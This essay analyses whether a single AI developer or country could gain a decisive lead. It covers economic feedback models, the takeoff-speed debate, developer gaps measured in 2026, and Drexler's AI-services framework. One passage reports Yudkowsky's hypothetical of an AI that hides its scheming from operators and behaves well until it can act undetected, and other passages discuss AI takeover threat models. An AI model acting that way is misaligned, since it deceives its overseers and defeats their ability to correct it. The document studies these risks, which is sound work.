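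Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he finds it surprisingly plausible. Suppose a company controls the only frontier AI and buys a trillion dollars' worth of machines and factories. The world's productive capital is worth about 400 trillion dollars. If rivals need nine months to catch up in AI, the company's machines would have to build copies of themselves every month to overtake the world in that time, since nine doublings turn 1 trillion into 512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI. He later decided that the scenario should start further along, after an intelligence explosion in AI software, which made it more plausible to him.

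### Can a leader keep its technology to itself?

The objection that worries Davidson most is that rivals can copy the leader. They can reverse-engineer technology that the leader had to discover. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, with a graph of performance against computing effort, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to an AI can train their own systems on its output, and a foreign buyer can dismantle a robot or a chip.

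The leading country's companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. AI would supply abundant thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials lie outside the United States. American companies could earn far more by having their AI show German workers how to build robots in German factories than by keeping it at home, and production of the next generation of robots would then start in Germany too. To stop such deals, the government would have to ban sales that make its citizens richer. Davidson thinks a country would do this only with unusually tight coordination, for example after a coup by a small group. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

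According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals that have only today's AI, but not over rivals that are slightly behind. Rivals may stay close because, if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, pushing the frontier forward is harder than reaching it. Rivals that can steal the leader's model, and know how to run and improve it, may always be able to catch up.

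Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would be easier than this, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as it does now, copies will arrive after the originals are obsolete. He has since added that spying should become much harder once AI systems do the research, because hardly any humans would know the secrets.

How fast rivals can copy depends on what AI they have. If Germany has only human engineers, Kokotajlo is probably right. But if German engineers can use AI nearly as good as the leader's, their copying should speed up almost as much as the leader's inventing, and they start with a finished product to study. Secrecy therefore protects a leader that is far ahead much better than one that is only slightly ahead. Secrecy also doesn't protect technology that companies sell openly, and those sales may spread more knowledge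 than spies do.

### A model in which leads can grow or fade

The economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) built a model that can be used to calculate how much copying it takes to stop a lead from growing, which neither Kokotajlo nor Davidson calculates. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, he defines a decisive economic advantage as a condition in which economic feedback keeps widening an initial lead until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it is a capacity that the leader may or may not use to coerce others.

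The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they have put AI to work (z), the hardware available to run it (h), and income per person (y). All gaps are logarithms. Zero means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. These expressions give each gap's rate of change per year:

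technology: φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)

deployment: ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)

hardware: ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The other symbols measure feedback.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
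| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

λx includes the effect of copying. A value of −0.14 means that a technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive value represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower.

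Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as machinery. Capital can adjust quickly or slowly, and hardware can be plentiful or scarce, so there are four cases.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The lead grows if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | The lead grows if income expands the leader's hardware fast enough |
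| Capital adjusts slowly | The same test applies, but income gaps open later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology reinforce one another with delays |

With plentiful hardware, the lead fades only if λx + λz is negative and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. If λx and λz are both −0.2, each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, and λx × λz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, so the blocs move back toward equality. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead grows even though each gap alone would shrink. Wider use improves the technology and better technology widens use, and together these effects are stronger than copying. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

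He draws this case as paths on a chart, with the technology gap on one axis, the deployment gap on the other, and equality at the corner where the axes meet. The paths return to the corner when feedback is weak and move away from it when the flywheel is strong or the technology gap reinforces itself. In the example above, the paths reverse direction when β and ρ pass 0.2.

Scarce hardware slows the leader by limiting how much AI it can run. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, use more AI, improve its technology and become richer still. With λx = λh = −0.2 and μ = 0.1, this loop widens the lead whenever β is above 0.2, and the shortage then protects the leader from the poorer bloc.

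Sytsma models several scenarios that begin with the same six-month lead. In the "scaling wall" scenario, gaps shrink quickly and feedback is weak, so the follower catches up. In an intelligence explosion, every gap keeps growing. With a very strong flywheel, the income gap grows comparably large, even though the technology gap alone would shrink quickly. In the "stable gap" scenario, the leader stays moderately ahead for 20 years, but this depends on hardware being scarce. With plentiful hardware, β × ρ would be 0.08, above the 0.0225 threshold, so the lead would grow. With scarce hardware, the lead shrinks, but by the model's equations it takes about 30 years to halve.

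### How often does the lead grow?

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing values at random from the ranges above. The table gives the outcomes after 20 years.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Lead fades | Lead grows, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
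| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Quickly | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slowly | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Quickly | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slowly | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes whether the lead grows, but it makes an extreme gap more likely. To go from equality to a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader's economy must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income. But in runs where the lead grows and the gap stays below 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

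The table's percentages depend heavily on the range for λx, so they are not probabilities and do not show that dominance is more likely than not. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs have a positive λx and begin with an intelligence explosion already under way. With the other ranges as they are, no run with a positive λx can meet the conditions for a fading lead, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 leads had to grow.

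The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how much survives copying.

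Separating the runs with an explosion from those without is more informative. Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 have a positive λx. These are about 78 percent of the explosion runs. The other 82 are about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, and the lead fades in more than half of those 1,500 runs. Someone who gives an explosion a 10 percent chance, and accepts everything else in the model, would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time. At even odds, the chance is about 42 percent.

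The 82 runs do support Sytsma's claim that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary. In 80 of them, the leader grows by reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two are pure flywheels, because a leader that deploys AI widely soon runs short of hardware, and reinvestment then becomes the main source of growth. These slower routes also leave rivals more time. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 14.5 years without an explosion and about 10 years with one, though some runs with an explosion take as little as three.

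### Stopping a lead that has started to grow

Sytsma tests whether a follower could respond in time by taking each run that reaches a 100-fold gap, changing some of the values once the leader is five times as rich, and continuing the run. He tries two packages of policies. "Full-stack denial" represents tight controls on chips and restrictions on supply chains. In its medium form it lowers λx by 0.04, reduces β and μ by a fifth, and increases the effect of hardware shortages. "Ecosystem containment" represents standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other markets, and it mainly weakens the flywheel. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each package prevents within the 20 years.

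| Policy | Intelligence explosion? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When an explosion is under way, policies that slow deployment or hardware do not affect the source of the growth. Strong denial does, but it lowers λx by only 0.06, which is enough to bring it below zero only where the explosion was weak. The explosion's resistance to policy therefore depends partly on how strong Sytsma made the policies.

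In explosion runs, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower begins early, and that share falls quickly as the follower waits. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. This fits the runs without an explosion less well, because there strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

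Some of the model's simplifications make large gaps more likely. Sytsma keeps each run's feedback values constant for 20 years. He acknowledges that if followers copied more intensely as they fell further behind, fewer leads would grow, and the remaining runaway gaps would settle at a very large but finite size. He also assumes that AGI can replace human labor completely. He shows in an appendix that relaxing this assumption would change the speed of divergence but not necessarily prevent it. The model leaves out alliances, military force and AI that escapes its operators' control.

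An income gap also does not guarantee the power to dominate. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still prevent the United States from dictating to it. Davidson sets aside military responses, including sabotage by rivals. A 100-fold income gap might let a leader overcome such defenses, but neither he nor Sytsma shows that it would.

### What these models need to know

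The people who think a lead could grow into dominance have made their case with system-level models. Kokotajlo models projects that publish or hoard ideas, Davidson models economies that trade and copy, and Sytsma simulates two blocs linked by feedback. Nobody could get their results by examining the leader alone, because they also depend on what its rivals do. The value of the leader's secrets depends on how much its rivals publish, and a country with 40 percent of world output might outgrow divided rivals, but not rivals that trade with one another. λx combines the leader's self-improvement with the follower's copying, so it isn't a property of the leading AI alone.

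In these models, whether any actor comes to dominate depends on how the actors interact. So anyone who expects dominance because leads compound cannot also hold that earlier interaction changes nothing. The models include only a few projects or blocs, and they support the use of feedback models more than the use of large network or population models. The most useful addition would probably be a third bloc, because Davidson's argument depends on which countries trade with which, and Sytsma's model does not include a choice of partners.

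In Soares's sharp left turn, one system would become able to threaten the world without its lead having to compound over a long period. But this would lead to dominance only if the runner-up were some distance behind. If a second AI gained the same abilities a month later, the outcome would depend on what the first could do in that month.

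## Is takeoff slow, and are the leading developers close together?

The leading developer's time to act before rivals catch up depends on how abruptly AI improves and how far behind the runner-up is. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI will improve in many small steps. Most of them also expect several developers to stay close together, so that none gets far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

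### Christiano's test

In 2018, Paul Christiano made the slow-takeoff view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas world output now grows about 3 percent a year and takes more than 20 years to double.

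Christiano reasons that a somewhat worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so the worse version comes first, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much effect. If an AI could turn itself into a superintelligence in a day, he would expect that, years earlier, another system could have done it in a month, and the intelligence explosion would have started then. Before that there would have been systems that only doubled the speed of AI research, and before those, systems that helped a little.

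Heavy investment should also make big leads rare. DeepMind jumped a few years ahead with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but it was a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the pace. Christiano expects companies to be spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars by the time AI can do its own research, and a team can't easily find a huge improvement that such an industry has missed. He allows that somebody might still pull ahead.

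Christiano thought that even an AI no smarter than a chimpanzee, if designed to be useful, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. But he argued that such an AI would arrive in a world that already had slightly weaker systems, and where governments and companies had already reacted to them. He thought the history of technology mostly supported this view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

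### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered this essay in September 2021. He accepts that a slightly worse system usually comes before a better one, but denies that the worse system will have nearly as much effect.

One of his examples is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 more, the reaction dies out, and if they produce 1,001, it grows. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold, although the two differ by only 0.2 percent per generation. AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold. If it did, the system from a month earlier would have given no warning, and a rival that had that system would not have comparable power.

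Like Soares, he appeals to evolution, arguing that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected apes for the ability to do science, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage and so won't leave such large gains unclaimed until the end. Yudkowsky answers that evolution turned an ape into a human with fairly few genetic changes, so a small change in design can open up many fields at once. The human case shows that such a threshold is possible, but not how likely AI developers are to meet one.

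An AI's behavior might change suddenly even if its skill grew smoothly. Yudkowsky imagines a system that could hide 95 percent of its scheming from its operators. Such a system would do better to behave well until it was sure it could hide everything, and only then act. Until then, rival developers and governments would see nothing to react to.

Yudkowsky also thinks world output is the wrong thing to measure. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is testing and approval. Rules about housing, medicine and migration hold back growth in the same way, so he expected output to stay on its trend until an AI could ignore the rules. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to let AI build factories, robots and power lines.

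This made the dispute hard to settle by a bet. Christiano expected the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to rise fairly smoothly from a modest start. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a great leap within two would surprise him. Christiano fairly objected that a view compatible with both outcomes deserved no credit for later surprises. Years of steady progress also count only weakly against Yudkowsky, because he expects the break from the trend to come near the end. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the exchange.

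### Gradual progress over a short time

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a detailed model of gradual takeoff. Its forecast is now mostly of historical interest, but the model shows why a gradual takeoff need not be safe or involve many rivals.

As Astral Codex Ten explains the model, Davidson ranks AIs by the computation used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He guesses that the second AI needs between 10 and a billion times as much adjusted computation as the first, most likely around 10,000 times. Two feedback loops speed this up. Impressive results attract investors, who pay for larger training runs, and AI takes over more and more of the research.

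A rough calculation shows how strong the second loop could be. If 20,000 researchers need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson supposes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI matches people, because researchers will have used up the easy ideas. But training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a tenth of the computers that trained the first human-level system could run about 100 million copies. If these copies could share the work perfectly, they would finish the doubling in about two weeks. Davidson estimates that the first doubling would take about a month.

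The copies might also spend most of their time waiting for experiments, training runs or new chips. Davidson allowed for such bottlenecks and averaged many runs of his model, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. AI took about three years to go from doing 20 percent of jobs to doing all of them, and much more capable systems followed 1 to 12 months later. The explosion did not happen under a set of conservative inputs.

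Gradual progress can still produce one dominant actor if the gap between developers is long compared with the takeoff. For example, if superintelligence follows human-level AI after four months, without any abrupt step, a developer six months behind will still be short of the human level when the leader's system is far beyond it. Conversely, a sudden jump would leave three powerful actors if three laboratories made it within the same week.

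*Astral Codex Ten* describes Davidson's school as expecting a gradual, multipolar and potentially survivable takeoff, and Yudkowsky's as expecting a sudden, singular and catastrophic one. These are three separate disagreements, since someone could expect gradual progress and many rivals but still think that all of them will build AI they can't control. Davidson's model mostly doesn't address whether developers can control what they build.

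### Gaps between the leading developers

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 14-point gap between models corresponds to roughly 12 months. The table converts point gaps to months for models from five developers that were available by late May 2026.

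| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

Three American companies were within about three months of one another. Their order was probably less certain than even that small gap implies, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, about 156 to 167, includes the Gemini and Claude scores.

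scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that any gap in months depends on the choice of method. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose the leader released a model scoring 50 in January and one scoring 60 in July, and a rival reaches 55 in October. The rival is nine months behind the January model and three months behind the July model. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 55 in April, which makes the gap six months. scaling01 prefers the straight-line method.

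Epoch AI uses a different method to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in points was 8, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months. The estimated lag therefore ranges from four to nearly seven months, depending on the method.

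Gaps in particular skills are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026 and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

### The United States and China

According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

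Press reports in 2026 gave a more dramatic picture, usually in percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), published in July, cites figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence of 6 percent in June, 9 percent in May, and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October, which it called the lowest on record.

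By early December the gap looked much larger. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reports scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47, which is 28 percent below the leader. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost all of the top ten places.

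Much of the change came from Artificial Analysis revising its index at the end of October. It added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that developers can't see in advance. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. Qi thinks the new version is fairer, because long, difficult work now matters more than answering factual questions. If so, the small percentages reported earlier in the year understated the gap, because two models that both score close to full marks on an easy test look nearly equal.

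Percentages also don't directly measure time. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). Qi likewise thinks American companies are trying to stop their abilities from spreading, which would force followers to rely more on their own computing power, data and methods. The models of growing leads differ in how they treat this kind of copying, and the news from late 2026 suggests that leaders can make it harder.

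The number of developers behind the leader matters, as well as how far behind they are. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns leading among themselves. An American company might outlast any one of them and still have to compete with the next.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips and China had about 15 percent, a much wider gap than the one in test scores. Segal warns that AI able to improve itself could widen the distance between the leading countries and everybody else. He also treats the laboratories as powers, so the runner-up to an American company may well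 be another American company.

### Leads that public scores hide

Epoch AI says its estimates may understate how far open models trail, because these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. This may be because their developers tune them more heavily to the public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap had been smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

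The other reason is that leading companies don't always release their best models, whether for safety, commercial reasons or to keep an edge, and an index built from released models can't include systems that a company uses only internally. For example, Epoch AI's data include AI Co-Mathematician, a research system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 but had not released, and it has no score.

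Suppose one company uses each new model privately for five months before selling it, while a rival releases its own immediately. If the rival matches a model four months after it goes on sale, the public gap is four months but the real gap is nine. If both companies hold their models back for five months, the public gap equals the real one. Public scores are therefore a better guide to the order among companies with similar release habits, such as the three American leaders, than to the distance between those companies and developers that publish everything.

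Private models matter most if companies use them to build the next ones. The evaluation organization METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rivals had no such help from AI, a year at that pace would widen its lead by most of a year's ordinary progress. If they had the same help, the lead in months would stay the same. The December scores slightly favor the second possibility, since Anthropic's best public model was only three points ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. But much of the acceleration was recent, and some of its results might not have reached public models yet.

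### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's estimate moved the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimate that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent, even with the inputs of its most aggressive forecaster.

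All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

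They reach these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Main model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line projection of research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Projection from Anthropic's data on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Projection from staff reports of how much AI speeds their work | Mid-2028 |

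The methods share assumptions and much of the evidence comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecast is also sensitive to METR's range. If Anthropic's overall speed-up were a factor of 1.3 rather than 2, the part due to AI would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues call part of their analysis highly preliminary and say errors are possible, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

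Their views have also moved quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027, the group's scenario of a takeoff during that year. That pace pointed to a takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier, but three months later they were describing a speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. These swings are a reason not to treat any one date as settled. Segal notes that many leaders of the top laboratories also think superintelligence is possible within three to five years if results keep improving with scale, while other researchers are more skeptical.

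The November forecast partly supports both men in the 2021 exchange. AI is gradually speeding up research before it can do all of it, as Christiano predicted. But by his economic test, a takeoff on this schedule would probably count as fast. A doubling of world output over the four years ending in 2027 would have required growth of about 19 percent a year since the end of 2023, and actual growth has been far lower. The takeoff could count as slow only if output responded slowly and several more years passed before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky had warned that output might lag far behind the technology.

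### What a lead of months is worth

If takeoff is as close as Lifland and colleagues think, the present gaps between developers matter a great deal, because there is little time for them to change. The three American leaders appear to be a few months apart or less, and their lead over the best Chinese and open models is probably four to ten months, depending on the test. Kokotajlo thought a lead of thirty years of industrial-era progress would guarantee victory. A seven-month lead would match that only if research ran about 50 times as fast as it did in the industrial era.

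Research might reach that speed. Davidson's 2023 estimate is that going from human-level AI to something far beyond it would take between 1 and 12 months. If it took one month, a company three months ahead would have superintelligence before its nearest competitor reached human level. If it took twelve, three companies that reached human level within three months of one another would all be partway through the step at the same time. A three-month lead is therefore compatible with either one dominant actor or several, and public rankings can't distinguish the two cases because they contain no information about how long the step will take.

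Theft could also shorten a lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies build a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A forecaster can therefore expect an intelligence explosion within a year or so and still doubt that any developer will keep the results to itself. Lifland and colleagues propose an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and whether that works depends on how the many companies and states involved respond to one another.

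A developer several months behind the leader can still launch cyberattacks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open model it rated highest for hacking, could write working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A company trying to overpower all its rivals together would have to account for anyone who had downloaded such a model.

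## Could advanced AI consist of many services instead of one agent?

The value of a lead depends partly on what the leader would own. Many writers picture a single AI that can do almost anything and acts on its own goals. Eric Drexler, whose bounded services Soares criticized, proposes an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that he calls "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could do everything a general AI could do, including developing new services. No single system would need to do everything or have plans for the world.

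### High ability without long-range goals

A service, in this sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services are typically bounded, meaning that the system delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time.

Translation is Drexler's main example. An excellent translator needs to know a lot about history, psychology, chemistry and engineering, so a superhuman translation system might know more about the world than any person. It would still only turn one text into another and then stop. Optimizing it for quality and efficiency would push it to spend all its computation on translating, because any other use would slow it down. For the same reason, he writes, well-optimized parts of an AI development system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

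Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent AI could have terrible goals. Drexler points out that such an AI could equally have a small goal, such as finishing this page, and that gathering resources or resisting shutdown would not help it reach that goal.

He also separates competence from learning. The two go together in people, but an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Developers routinely train an AI system and then release a fixed version that does not change as it works. A superhuman system therefore need not be able to rewrite itself.

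### Why a group of agents need not act as one

Some AI safety researchers have assumed that a collection of very capable AIs would behave like a single agent. The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a numerical score, called its utility function. Drexler replies that the theorem covers individual agents but not groups. There is no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one.

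A voting example, not taken from his report, shows how consistency can be lost. Suppose three advisory services each rank three plans, and a majority vote decides between each pair.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Each service has consistent preferences, but the group prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z, and Z to X, so no utility function can describe the group's preferences.

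The example shows only that a group needs somebody or something to make it act as one, as managers and shared incentives do in companies. In Drexler's view, clients would often want to prevent AI services from doing so. They could have one service propose plans and a rival service find fault with them, and consult the two separately.

### Automating AI research piece by piece

The same reasoning changes how an intelligence explosion might look. Drexler (2019) argues in the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that AI systems come from research and development, which is "a bunch of tasks to automate", and that automating those tasks leads to technology that keeps improving itself.

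These tasks include designing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. They are loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2017, programs were searching for better network designs within limits that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the tasks, progress on each one speeds up the others, creating a feedback loop across the whole research process that doesn't require any individual system to modify itself.

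Drexler also argues that superhuman services could exist before any superhuman agent with open-ended goals. In the usual takeover story, an AI becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at manipulating people or defeating armies. In the interval, its developers could use it in their ordinary research process to build a wide range of bounded products that provide such services.

The services model is compatible with a fast takeoff. Drexler thinks automated research could move very fast and expects it to bring ordinary AI risks, such as failures, abuse and economic disruption, sooner than most people think.

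### Would wide access prevent dominance?

Bostrom describes "superpowers" an AI might have, such as superhuman hacking, strategic planning or social manipulation. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have each superpower at a time. Drexler contrasts this with a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by present standards but may be common in its own time. For example, a system that could break into any 2019 computer would have no special power if defenders had equally good tools.

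He expects the defenders to have them. Developers can run any AI program many times and train it on different data for different purposes, and many organizations do AI research. So the total ability outside any one system should exceed that system's own.

Drexler also proposes that people prepare for dangerous agents before they appear. One set of AI services would design attacks in simulation and another would design defenses. The simulated attackers would be allowed techniques that might never work in reality, while the defenders would have far more resources. Governments or other institutions would then deploy the defenses that held up, monitor what potentially hostile actors could physically do, and keep enough force ready to stop them. Superintelligent agents that did not share human values could then exist without being able to take over.

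This plan needs time between the first superhuman services and the first agent with open-ended goals. The argument that services would come first allows for that time but doesn't guarantee it, because somebody could immediately use the services to build such an agent. Drexler grants that the services would make such agents easier to build, and he thinks somebody probably will build them unless others actively prevent it.

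A larger gap concerns ownership. He concedes that if one group's research tools are private and improve quickly, its lead over the second group could become very wide and give it a decisive strategic advantage. He says automated research is compatible with both strong centralization and continued decentralization. A single company could own ten thousand specialized services and direct all of them against its rivals.

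The services model weakens the case that one AI will take over by itself much more than it weakens the case that one company or state will. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage covers all three. Wide access to AI services would keep a company from becoming dominant only if its rivals could use services nearly as good as its own and the company could not switch those services off.

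### What can go wrong between services

If no single agent dominates, the outcome depends partly on how services, firms and users affect one another. Drexler expects harmful, unintended interactions among services to be a routine problem that developers learn to recognize. He also expects services to help criminals, and to please people in ways that harm them, as addictive games do. A group of connected services might begin to act like a power-seeking agent without being designed to. He is especially worried about systems built to maximize money.

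Such trouble can arise from simple feedback. Suppose two shops list the same rare book and each leaves its pricing to a program. One program charges 1 percent less than the other shop, to win customers. The other shop doesn't have the book and would have to buy it from the first, so its program charges 27 percent more. Each round of updates multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26, so a book that starts at 50 dollars costs nearly 5,000 dollars after twenty rounds.

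If the first shop undercut by 25 percent instead, the multiplier would be 0.75 × 1.27, or about 0.95, and the price would drift down. Each rule makes sense for the shop that uses it, but you can't tell from either rule alone which way the price will go.

People use system-level models to answer this kind of question, and a world of services would raise many more like it. Drexler does not build such models, but he asks for studies of which combinations of services cause trouble. His claim that developers could notice and avoid the bad combinations is a forecast, and he supports it mainly with general engineering experience.

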